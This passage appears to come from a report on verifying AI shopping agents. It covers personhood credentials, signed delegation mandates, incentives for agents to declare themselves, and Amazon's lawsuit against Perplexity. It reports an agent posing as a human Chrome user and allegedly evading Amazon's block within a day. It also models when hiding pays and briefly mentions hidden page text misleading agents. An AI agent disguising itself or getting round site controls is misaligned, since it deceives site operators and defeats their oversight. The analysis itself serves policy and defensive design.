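2. When Ada buys a ticket, her phone gives the site a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the private key for one of the keys on the list. The site doesn't learn which one.
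3. The phone also sends a nullifier, a number calculated from her private key and the identity of the site. It is always the same for this site and different for any other.
4. The site looks up the nullifier in its records. If it has sold fewer than two tickets against that number, it sells her one and updates the count.

A toy version shows how the proof and the nullifier can work. Every result is the remainder after division by 23. Ada's private key is 7, and her public key is 17, the remainder of 5⁷.

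To prove that it knows the private key, her phone picks a random number, say 6, and sends the site 5⁶, which leaves 8. The site then tosses a coin. On heads, it asks for the random number and checks that 5⁶ does leave 8. On tails, it asks for the random number plus the private key, which is 13, and checks that 5¹³ leaves the same remainder as 8 × 17. Both leave 21. (If the sum reaches 22, the phone subtracts 22, which doesn't affect the check.)

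The site can't work out the private key because it never sees the sum and the random number in the same round. A tout who doesn't know the key can prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both, so he fails half the time. Twenty rounds, each with a new random number, cut his chance of passing them all to about one in a million.

In this simple version, the site learns which public key is Ada's. More elaborate proofs apply the same idea to the whole list and show only that she knows the private key for one of the entries.

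To make the nullifier, Ada's phone uses the site's public number, say 10. It calculates 10⁷, which leaves a remainder of 14, and sends the 14. For another site whose number is 12, it would send 16. Anyone could work back from these small numbers to the 7, but with numbers of realistic size, nobody can do so in practice or tell that both nullifiers came from the same person. The proof must also show that the phone calculated the nullifier from the same private key. Otherwise a tout could invent a new number for every order.

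The site in this example can still see that the same unnamed person bought both tickets. It could prevent this by giving each concert two public numbers, one per ticket. Ada would then have exactly two valid nullifiers for each concert, and the site couldn't link them to each other or to her purchases for other concerts.

A ticket seller may learn who Ada is anyway. She will probably pay with a card in her name, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that websites can often recognise a visitor from her browser. The credential is useful to the seller mainly for counting people instead of accounts.

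### Lending the proof to an agent

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from World (formerly Worldcoin), a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. An applicant visits an Orb, a sphere that photographs her face and irises to confirm that she is a unique human (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). Adler and colleagues list World ID as the largest "proof-of-personhood" system, with 6 million sign-ups by July 2024, but leave open whether it meets their definition of a personhood credential.

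In October 2026 World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but users still need an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, even as it announced new or expanded links with companies such as Zoom, Tinder and Shopify.

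World launched AgentKit on 17 March 2026, according to *World AgentKit Explained* (Niels, 2026). It lets an AI agent use a verified person's proof of personhood. World first offered it as a toolkit for developers and later opened it to individuals. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* explains that a user needs a verified World ID, World's app and a supported agent, such as Claude Code or OpenClaw. She connects her proof through a web interface, creates an API key and links the agent to it.

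A service can then set limits per person. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how this works for free trials. A registry called AgentBook links each agent's cryptocurrency wallet to an anonymous identifier for the human behind it, and the service counts uses against that identifier, so two agents with the same human share one allowance. An agent whose allowance has run out, or that isn't in the registry, can still pay through x402.

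AgentKit could apply the same kind of count to concert tickets. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that payment alone can't make ticket sales fair, because agents that can pay can buy every ticket. His argument seems right, although he is promoting his employer's product.

The registry could compromise Ada's privacy. If every service receives the same identifier for her, two services could compare records and find out that her agents had visited both. Adler and colleagues' definition rules out such linking, so to comply, a system built on a shared registry would need to give each service a different identifier.

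AgentKit also doesn't show the seller what Ada asked her agent to buy.

### Permission from a named user

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an agent to prove what its user has allowed it to do. The proposal builds on two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service access to her data on another, such as letting an online calendar read her flight bookings. OpenID Connect adds a way to log in through a provider such as Google.

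In their scheme, Ada's agent has three tokens, or signed records, to show to the ticket site:

- an ID token, in which the login provider vouches for Ada
- an agent-ID token, which describes the agent and can list its limitations
- a delegation token, in which Ada gives this agent permission to do certain things.

Ada signs the delegation token herself. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a short code computed from each, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent. It should also have an expiry date or an address where the site can check whether she has withdrawn it. The site verifies the signatures, checks that the tokens belong together and compares the order with the permissions.

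Writing the permissions is harder than checking the signatures. Ada would probably ask for "two decent seats, not too expensive". A language model might interpret this sensibly, but the site can't check an order against such a vague request, and hidden text on a web page could change how the agent interprets it. South and colleagues conclude that plain language isn't reliable enough by itself. They suggest that a model translate the request into rules, such as a spending limit and a list of permitted sites, for Ada to approve and ordinary software to enforce. Her agent then can't exceed the limit even if something later misleads it.

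They do not measure how reliably models produce such rules, leaving that to future work. They also warn that users may miss subtle mistakes in the translation, especially when the rules are long.

Unlike a personhood credential, a delegation token is tied to a particular user's identity or account. The login provider may also be able to see every site where the user's agent uses the token. South and colleagues suggest giving the user a different pseudonym at each site, or using credentials that she can show without involving the provider each time.

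### Ada's purchase, from instruction to receipt

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies signed permission to shopping. More than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, took over the protocol in April 2026. In July, Lumar's *AP2* page still described the protocol's adoption as "early pilots".

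AP2 calls a signed permission a mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate of either type sets limits for a future purchase, while a closed one approves one particular purchase.

Suppose tickets go on sale while Ada is asleep, and she wants her agent to buy two for at most £100 in total. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

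1. Ada gives her agent the instruction. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for two tickets to the concert and an open payment mandate for up to £100. Both include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and both should expire as soon as is practical.
2. A "trusted surface" shows Ada the limits and obtains her signature. This is a screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, because the specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.
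3. When the sale opens, the agent chooses two seats. The seller sends back a signed record of the order, including the seats and the price.
4. The agent creates closed mandates for this exact order and signs them with its own key. Each contains a code computed from the seller's record, so the mandates don't match any other order.
5. The agent sends both payment mandates to the company that holds Ada's payment details. That company checks that the payment is within her limits and returns a payment credential for this purchase.
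6. The agent sends the seller the payment credential and both checkout mandates. The seller checks that the order is the one it offered and that it meets Ada's conditions.
7. The seller's payment processor checks that the credential is for this order and takes the money.
8. The seller issues a receipt for the order, and the payment processor issues one for the payment. If Ada later disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts together show what she and the agent approved.

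The agent should show each company only the limits that company needs to check. If the £100 limit is only in the payment mandate, the seller doesn't have to see it. This protects Ada from a seller who might otherwise raise the price to £100.

If Ada is awake, she can approve the final order herself, and the agent doesn't need open mandates. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout would often work just as well in that case.

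If a misled agent orders twenty tickets, the mandate shows the seller that Ada allowed only two, and the seller must reject the order. A signed web request can't prevent such an order.

They are less help if the mistake comes earlier, when the agent turns an instruction into a mandate. AP2 doesn't specify how to do this. If Ada asks for Saturday and her agent writes Sunday, she may approve the mandate without noticing, and her signature then becomes evidence that she wanted Sunday. The specification also allows mandates on the authority of approved agent providers. If the seller relies on Shopper in this way, it has only Shopper's word that Ada agreed.

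An agent might also use one permission twice. If it sends Ada's open mandates to two ticket sites at the same moment, each site receives valid permission for two tickets, and she could end up with four. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, but this rule relies on the agent, which the specification treats as untrusted. The company holding Ada's payment details could catch the second payment if it keeps track of the first. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2, and describes another protocol that sets aside part of the user's limit before a purchase goes ahead, so that two simultaneous orders can't both spend the same £100.

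Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, focuses on whether the seller can trust the agent. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets each agent before giving it a key. The agent then signs its requests and tells the seller what it intends to do, whether the seller already knows the customer, and how she will pay. A valid signature shows that the agent has passed Visa's checks, which is useful to a seller that has never heard of Shopper, but it isn't evidence of the limits Ada set.

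Neither Visa's protocol nor AP2 is designed to detect when one person controls several accounts. A ticket tout can sign genuine mandates for forty accounts and use an approved agent for each. A seller that wants to enforce a limit of two tickets per fan would therefore also need something like a personhood credential.

### The difficulty moves to the issuer

A CAPTCHA tests visitors when they reach a site. With personhood credentials and signed permissions, the difficult checks happen earlier, and the site only has to verify a proof or a signature. This works equally well for people who are slow at puzzles, and better image recognition doesn't help an agent forge a signature. But someone still has to decide whether an applicant is a human who doesn't already have a credential, whether the person logging in is Ada, or whether an agent should get a key from Visa.

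An issuer can use a better test than a ticket site can. It can spend ten minutes on each person, ask them to come to an office and let them appeal a rejection. Enrolling people remotely removes much of this advantage. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tools could already fake a selfie to match a driving licence, and called for a review of the standards for remote identity checks.

An issuer's mistakes can also do more damage than a failed CAPTCHA. A script that beats a CAPTCHA gets into one site, usually for one visit, while a tout who enrols under a false identity can use the resulting credential at every site that accepts it until it expires.

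### Credentials for sale or hire

A real person can enrol honestly and then let someone else use her credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service doesn't limit how often people can use a credential. In these farms, workers would verify accounts and hand them to AI agents, much as CAPTCHA workers now sell answers.

A per-person limit makes this trade much harder. One worker can solve CAPTCHAs for a tout all day, but can lend him only one credential per issuer. If the site accepts one issuer and allows two seats per credential, the tout needs 250 people to buy 500 seats. If it accepts three issuers, he needs only 84 people who each have all three credentials.

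That may still be worthwhile for the tout. At a profit of $50 per ticket, each borrowed credential earns him $100, so he could pay its owner $30 and keep $70. Someone with no interest in the concert might accept. His cost per ticket would be $15, compared with about 30 cents in the earlier CAPTCHA example, and he would have to recruit hundreds of people instead of opening one account with a solving service.

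Adler and colleagues reply that people will be reluctant to sell their only credential, and that expiry dates and repeated checks reduce its value to a buyer. Sites can also suspend a credential after abuse. These measures work well against an outright sale but less well against a loan for one evening, because the owner keeps her phone and can pass any later check herself. AgentKit is designed to let people lend their proof to software. It shows that a verified person linked the agent to her World ID, but she may have linked a tout's agent for money. A ticket seller could make such loans less useful by asking for the same proof again at the concert entrance.

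If Ada's phone is lost or stolen, the issuer should cancel her old credential before giving her a new one. But an issuer that protected her privacy by not recording which credential was hers won't know which to cancel. If it replaces credentials too freely, people can falsely claim a loss to get a second one. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire so soon that Ada can wait for the next one.

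### Who is left out, and who is in charge

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. A system based on passports or national identity cards would exclude them. Nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, but applicants for World ID must be able to reach an Orb. Biometric systems may also be less accurate for some groups than for others.

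One reply is to make proof of personhood optional. Browserbase gives a better browser to agents with a valid AgentKit proof and a standard one to other agents that pay. This is a reasonable compromise when the company can supply everyone. It works less well for a concert with more fans than seats, because every seat the seller reserves for verified people is one others can't buy.

Biometric enrolment also requires people to trust the issuer with sensitive data. Ada can replace a stolen key, but not her irises. Several governments have investigated or restricted Worldcoin's data collection, though some have since lifted their restrictions. World has published designs for the Orb, but Adler and colleagues point out that these don't fully settle whether a particular device is safe. They respond to the objection mainly by arguing that personhood credentials don't need biometrics. British Columbia's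 government already issues a similar credential.

Issuers would also have considerable power. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers. But having more issuers loosens the limit on purchases, since each extra one the ticket site accepts lets a tout buy two more tickets in his own name.

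World also has its own cryptocurrency, WLD. Torpey reports that the investment company Pantera Capital is an early partner for World's identity checks on Zoom and led a $52.5 million purchase of WLD in July 2026. Early business customers may therefore have reasons to adopt the system besides its quality. Altman's position is also awkward, since OpenAI sells the kind of agents that World offers to vouch for. *Personhood credentials*, two of whose lead authors worked at OpenAI, states that it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

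### Permissions that are too broad

A signed permission protects Ada only if its limits match what she wants. If she signs a mandate for "any concert, up to £1,000", her agent can buy tickets she would never have chosen and still pass every check.

Excessive access can do harm even when nobody is dishonest. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's own access rights. The agent can read text but can't process video, so it recommends a diagnosis without using a specialist's recorded assessment. It attaches a warning that it didn't use all the information, but the doctor overlooks it. If the agent's credential had listed its limitations, the portal could have asked a person to review the recording.

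One remedy is to give an agent narrow permissions and have it ask when it needs more, but people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading them. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine actions and a request to the user for unusual or risky ones. Ada's agent, for example, might be free to choose any two seats under £100 but have to ask before accepting a different date.

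Clear permissions could also help to settle who pays for a mistake. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for what someone does on her behalf if an outsider could reasonably believe that she had authorised it. How courts will apply this to AI agents is uncertain. If a seller can check what Ada permitted, it has less need to rely on appearances, and Ada has better evidence if her agent exceeded its permission. Her case would presumably be harder to argue if that permission were very broad.

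Companies can't necessarily escape responsibility by blaming their software. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The decision treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the company responsible.

### Is the agent itself a person?

None of these credentials shows that an AI is a person, morally or legally. Adler and colleagues take no position on whether future AI systems should count as moral persons or receive legal personhood. A personhood credential is evidence about the human who enrolled, even when her agent presents it. A delegation token shows what Ada allowed the agent to do, but a simple script could carry the same token. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being full moral status, and no issuer tests for it at enrolment. The law decides what has legal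 personhood, and can extend it to companies. An AI's inability to get a personhood credential doesn't count against its having moral status either, because the issuer would reject any applicant that isn't human.

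## Why an agent would declare itself: disclosure rules and incentives

Shopper's signature and Ada's mandate help the ticket site only if her agent presents them. A tout's agent can omit both and browse as though it were a person. Shopper can have its agent do the same if it expects the site to turn away agents that declare themselves. The site can't force a visitor to say what it is, but it can make agents better off declaring themselves than hiding.

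### When declaring pays

Suppose a successful visit is worth 1 to whoever runs the agent. If the agent declares itself, the site admits it with probability a. If it hides, the site catches it with probability d, and it then gets nothing and pays a penalty c. The penalty is in the same units as the visit, so c = 2 means that getting caught costs twice what the visit would have been worth. On average, hiding is worth (1 − d) for the visits that succeed, minus d·c for the penalties. The agent does at least as well by declaring itself if

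a ≥ (1 − d) − d·c.

In the Proof of Human comparison, hCaptcha flagged at most 16% of the agents' runs. With d = 0.16 and no penalty, declaring is worthwhile for an agent only if the site admits at least 84% of declared agents. If the detector catches 95% of agents, that threshold falls to 5%. With d still at 0.16, a penalty of c = 2 lowers the threshold from 84% to 52%.

If a site blocks every declared agent, a is 0, and declaring is worthwhile only if hiding is worth nothing or less. With no penalty, the detector would have to catch every agent. With a detector that catches 16% of agents, the penalty would have to be at least 5.25 times the value of the visit. So a site that has a weak detector and blocks every declared agent gives developers a good reason not to declare theirs.

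A site can also give an agent limited access instead of fully admitting or blocking it. To make this possible, *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents add a few standard lines to each web request, giving their name, their purpose and whom they represent. If the limits make a visit worth half as much to the agent, the effect is the same as a = 0.5. This would persuade an agent to declare itself if it faced the stronger detector, but not the weaker one.

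The calculation assumes a single attempt. If the agent can return without penalty after getting caught, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will get past the 95% detector about 23% of the time, so the site would have to admit about 23% of declared agents instead of 5%. An agent could also declare itself first and hide only if it is refused. It loses very little by doing this unless the site can connect the two visits, as it can when Ada has to log in.

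The numbers also differ between visitors. Shopper has a brand and many customers, and a site that catches it hiding its agents can block all those customers or sue it. The tout may lose only an account, and he has little to gain from honesty because a seller that knew who he was would refuse to serve him. Under the same policy, Shopper could therefore decide to declare its agents while the tout keeps his hidden.

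A site also can't simply raise the penalty for hiding, because some of the visitors it penalises will be people. In the earlier example of 10,000 visits, 500 came from agents, and 71% of the detector's flags were right. If 400 of those agents declare themselves, the detector flags 95 of the remaining 100 but still flags 190 people, so only a third of its flags are right. The share of penalties that falls on people therefore rises as more agents declare themselves.

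### What agent products disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found no documented disclosure by default for 21 of them. Seven published stable identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and 16 had no clear statement of how they behave on websites. The survey covers only what companies document, so some products may disclose more than it reports. Adoption of Web Bot Auth may also have improved the figures since.

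*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) examined how chatbots appear to websites when they look something up. A canary token is a distinctive piece of text planted on a web page, and if a chatbot later repeats it, the researchers can work out which visit supplied it. Duck.ai fetched pages under its own declared name, DuckAssistBot. The chatbot Reka received text through Google's search crawler and through a visitor that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Claude received text through the crawler of the search engine Brave.

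Blocking AI crawlers by name won't stop a chatbot that reads search results, though such a chatbot isn't necessarily hiding anything. The study offers only indirect evidence about agents that place orders, because they have to visit the site.

A website can more easily block an agent that gives its name. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information. Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, gave Amazon no such name to put in robots.txt, the file where websites list unwanted bots. According to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), Amazon had to rely on its Conditions of Use instead.

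Staying anonymous didn't protect Muse for long. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, and that people who had sent it shopping saw a message about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon evidently had a way to recognise Muse. A well-known product is probably easier to detect than a tout's private agent, because a site's engineers can install it and study it. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

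### Amazon's rules for agents

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require every agent to put "Agent/" and its name in the User-Agent line of each request. Agents must also truthfully answer any question on the site about whether they are human, and must not imitate the speed of human typing or complete CAPTCHAs. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record from a service that monitors companies' terms, shows the clause still in place in August 2026 and lists it as unique among 352 platforms.

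Under these terms, a CAPTCHA no longer has to be too hard for an agent, because an agent that solves it breaks the rules. The puzzle serves as a notice that agents are not allowed, which a tout's agent can ignore.

The terms also let Amazon limit or refuse any agent at its sole discretion, so an agent that follows all the disclosure rules may still not be allowed to shop.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

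The main court case about undeclared agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

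In its complaint, which Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* quotes, Amazon objects that Comet presents itself as Google Chrome and "covertly poses as a human customer". Amazon argued that it needs to know when an agent is in a customer's account because criminals can hijack such agents and steal data. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports a further allegation that Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got round it.

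Perplexity argues that an agent has its user's permissions, so a customer who may shop on Amazon may have Comet do it for her. It told the court that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Perplexity also called the suit an attempt to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising, according to the law firm Jones Day's account of the case, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

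Ropes & Gray's legal summary, *Tool or Intruder* (2026), notes that Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise its agent, Comet, and block it. The calculation above predicts this, because Amazon was offering declared agents almost no chance of admission. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) also reports that Amazon said it couldn't distinguish Comet's activity from a person's.

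On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken federal and Californian computer-crime law. She ordered the company to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued and to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order about a week later and threw it out on 4 August.

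The appeals court's reasoning depends on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, and that exchanging screenshots and instructions doesn't amount to entering Amazon's servers.

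The court was also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). But it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

So the ruling means only that, on these facts, Perplexity probably didn't break anti-hacking law, not that an agent may hide. The facts could easily be different for Ada. Her agent uses a remote browser on Shopper's computers, so the requests come from Shopper, and a court might decide that Shopper is the one accessing the site.

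MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out. The case is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Constantin points out that the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

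Under a contract claim, the customer is the person who has most clearly promised that her agent will identify itself, because Amazon's pop-up about Muse refers to conditions "to which our customers have agreed". In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal exposure this leaves users with.

Goldman also cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. If the user is always the one who accesses the site, he suggests, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued the brokers instead, or perhaps RMG's defeat shows that Amazon should beat Perplexity under some other legal theory. He expects courts to look more closely at how much an agent's maker helps its users, but nobody knows yet how much help would make the maker liable.

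### What disclosure laws require

Three laws often come up in discussions of bots, but none clearly requires Ada's agent to tell a ticket site that it is an AI agent.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not this one. The duty is owed to human beings, not companies. If Ada's agent rings the box office, the employee who answers should learn that the caller is an AI, but there seems to be nobody to inform if the agent fills in an online order form that only software reads.

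California's 2018 bot-disclosure law also concerns deception of people, and is narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only where the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A bot that clearly discloses what it is doesn't break this law. The statute counts companies as persons, so a ticket seller might try to invoke it, but the seller would have a weak case against Ada, because an agent that places a real order and pays for it hasn't deceived the seller about the order's content.

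The BOTS Act of 2016, the US ticket-bot law, forbids bypassing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or queue rules, and it restricts the sale of tickets obtained that way. It does not require bots to disclose themselves to people or websites. A scalper who uses many agents to evade a two-ticket limit breaks the law even if the agents are openly declared. An undeclared agent that buys two tickets without bypassing a security measure does not break it.

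The case is harder when an agent solves a CAPTCHA while buying two tickets for Ada. If the seller uses the CAPTCHA to enforce its ticket limit, the agent may have bypassed a security measure even though Ada stayed within the limit. The Act has no explicit exception for buyers like her. The legal risk is lower if the agent hands the CAPTCHA to Ada to solve.

For now, then, a website that wants agents to declare themselves has to write the duty into its own terms.

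### Should a user's agent have to declare itself?

Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. A spokesperson said such services should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. These demands are separate, because a person could agree that Ada's agent should say what it is without agreeing that the site may refuse it for any reason.

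*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) takes roughly that position. It argues that agents should have to identify themselves, because an agent that uses a subscriber's login without doing so looks just like a malicious bot, and the site has no way to see and respect the subscriber's permission. In return, a site should presume that an agent may do whatever its user may do, and should disclose which agents it blocks and why. The agent could show that somebody has authorised it without saying who. These terms are better for Ada than Amazon's, and probably easier to enforce. The presumption raises *a*, so honest developers would have less reason to break the rule.

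The main argument against any such duty is the traditional view that a browser works for the person using it, which is why engineers call it a "user agent". Educated Guesswork defends this view and points out that browsers have used misleading names for years. Chrome's User-Agent line mentions Mozilla and Safari, and the smaller browsers Vivaldi and Brave mostly present themselves as Chrome because websites often treat unfamiliar browsers worse. On this view, Comet's choice of name looks more like a common precaution than a fraud.

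Educated Guesswork also worries that if Amazon's argument lets a site's terms make Ada's software announce itself so that the site can turn it away, the same terms could exclude ad blockers. Amazon has an obvious interest in turning agents away, because it sells prominent places in its search results and an agent can ignore them. Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall* adds that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and that critics fear Amazon's rules will keep competitors out. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

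The comparison with a browser gets weaker as the agent makes more decisions. Perplexity likened its assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout, but Safari doesn't choose the product. Educated Guesswork concedes that the maker of an agentic browser could send it commands the user never asked for, so a request from Ada's computer doesn't prove that Ada is directing the agent. Hidden text on a page can also mislead an agent. A seller that knew an agent was shopping could ask Ada to confirm an unusual order, but the information helps her only if the seller uses it that way.

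A duty to declare can also burden some users more than others. A blind customer who relies on an agent would have to disclose that on every visit, and the site could then refuse her.

The strength of the case for disclosure depends on whom the agent is dealing with. A person who answers the phone has a good claim to know whether the caller is human, since she may speak differently to a machine or not want to speak to one. A site that merely shows Ada a public page has a much weaker claim. The ticket seller's claim falls somewhere between these, since enforcing its purchase limit gives it a fair reason to ask questions.
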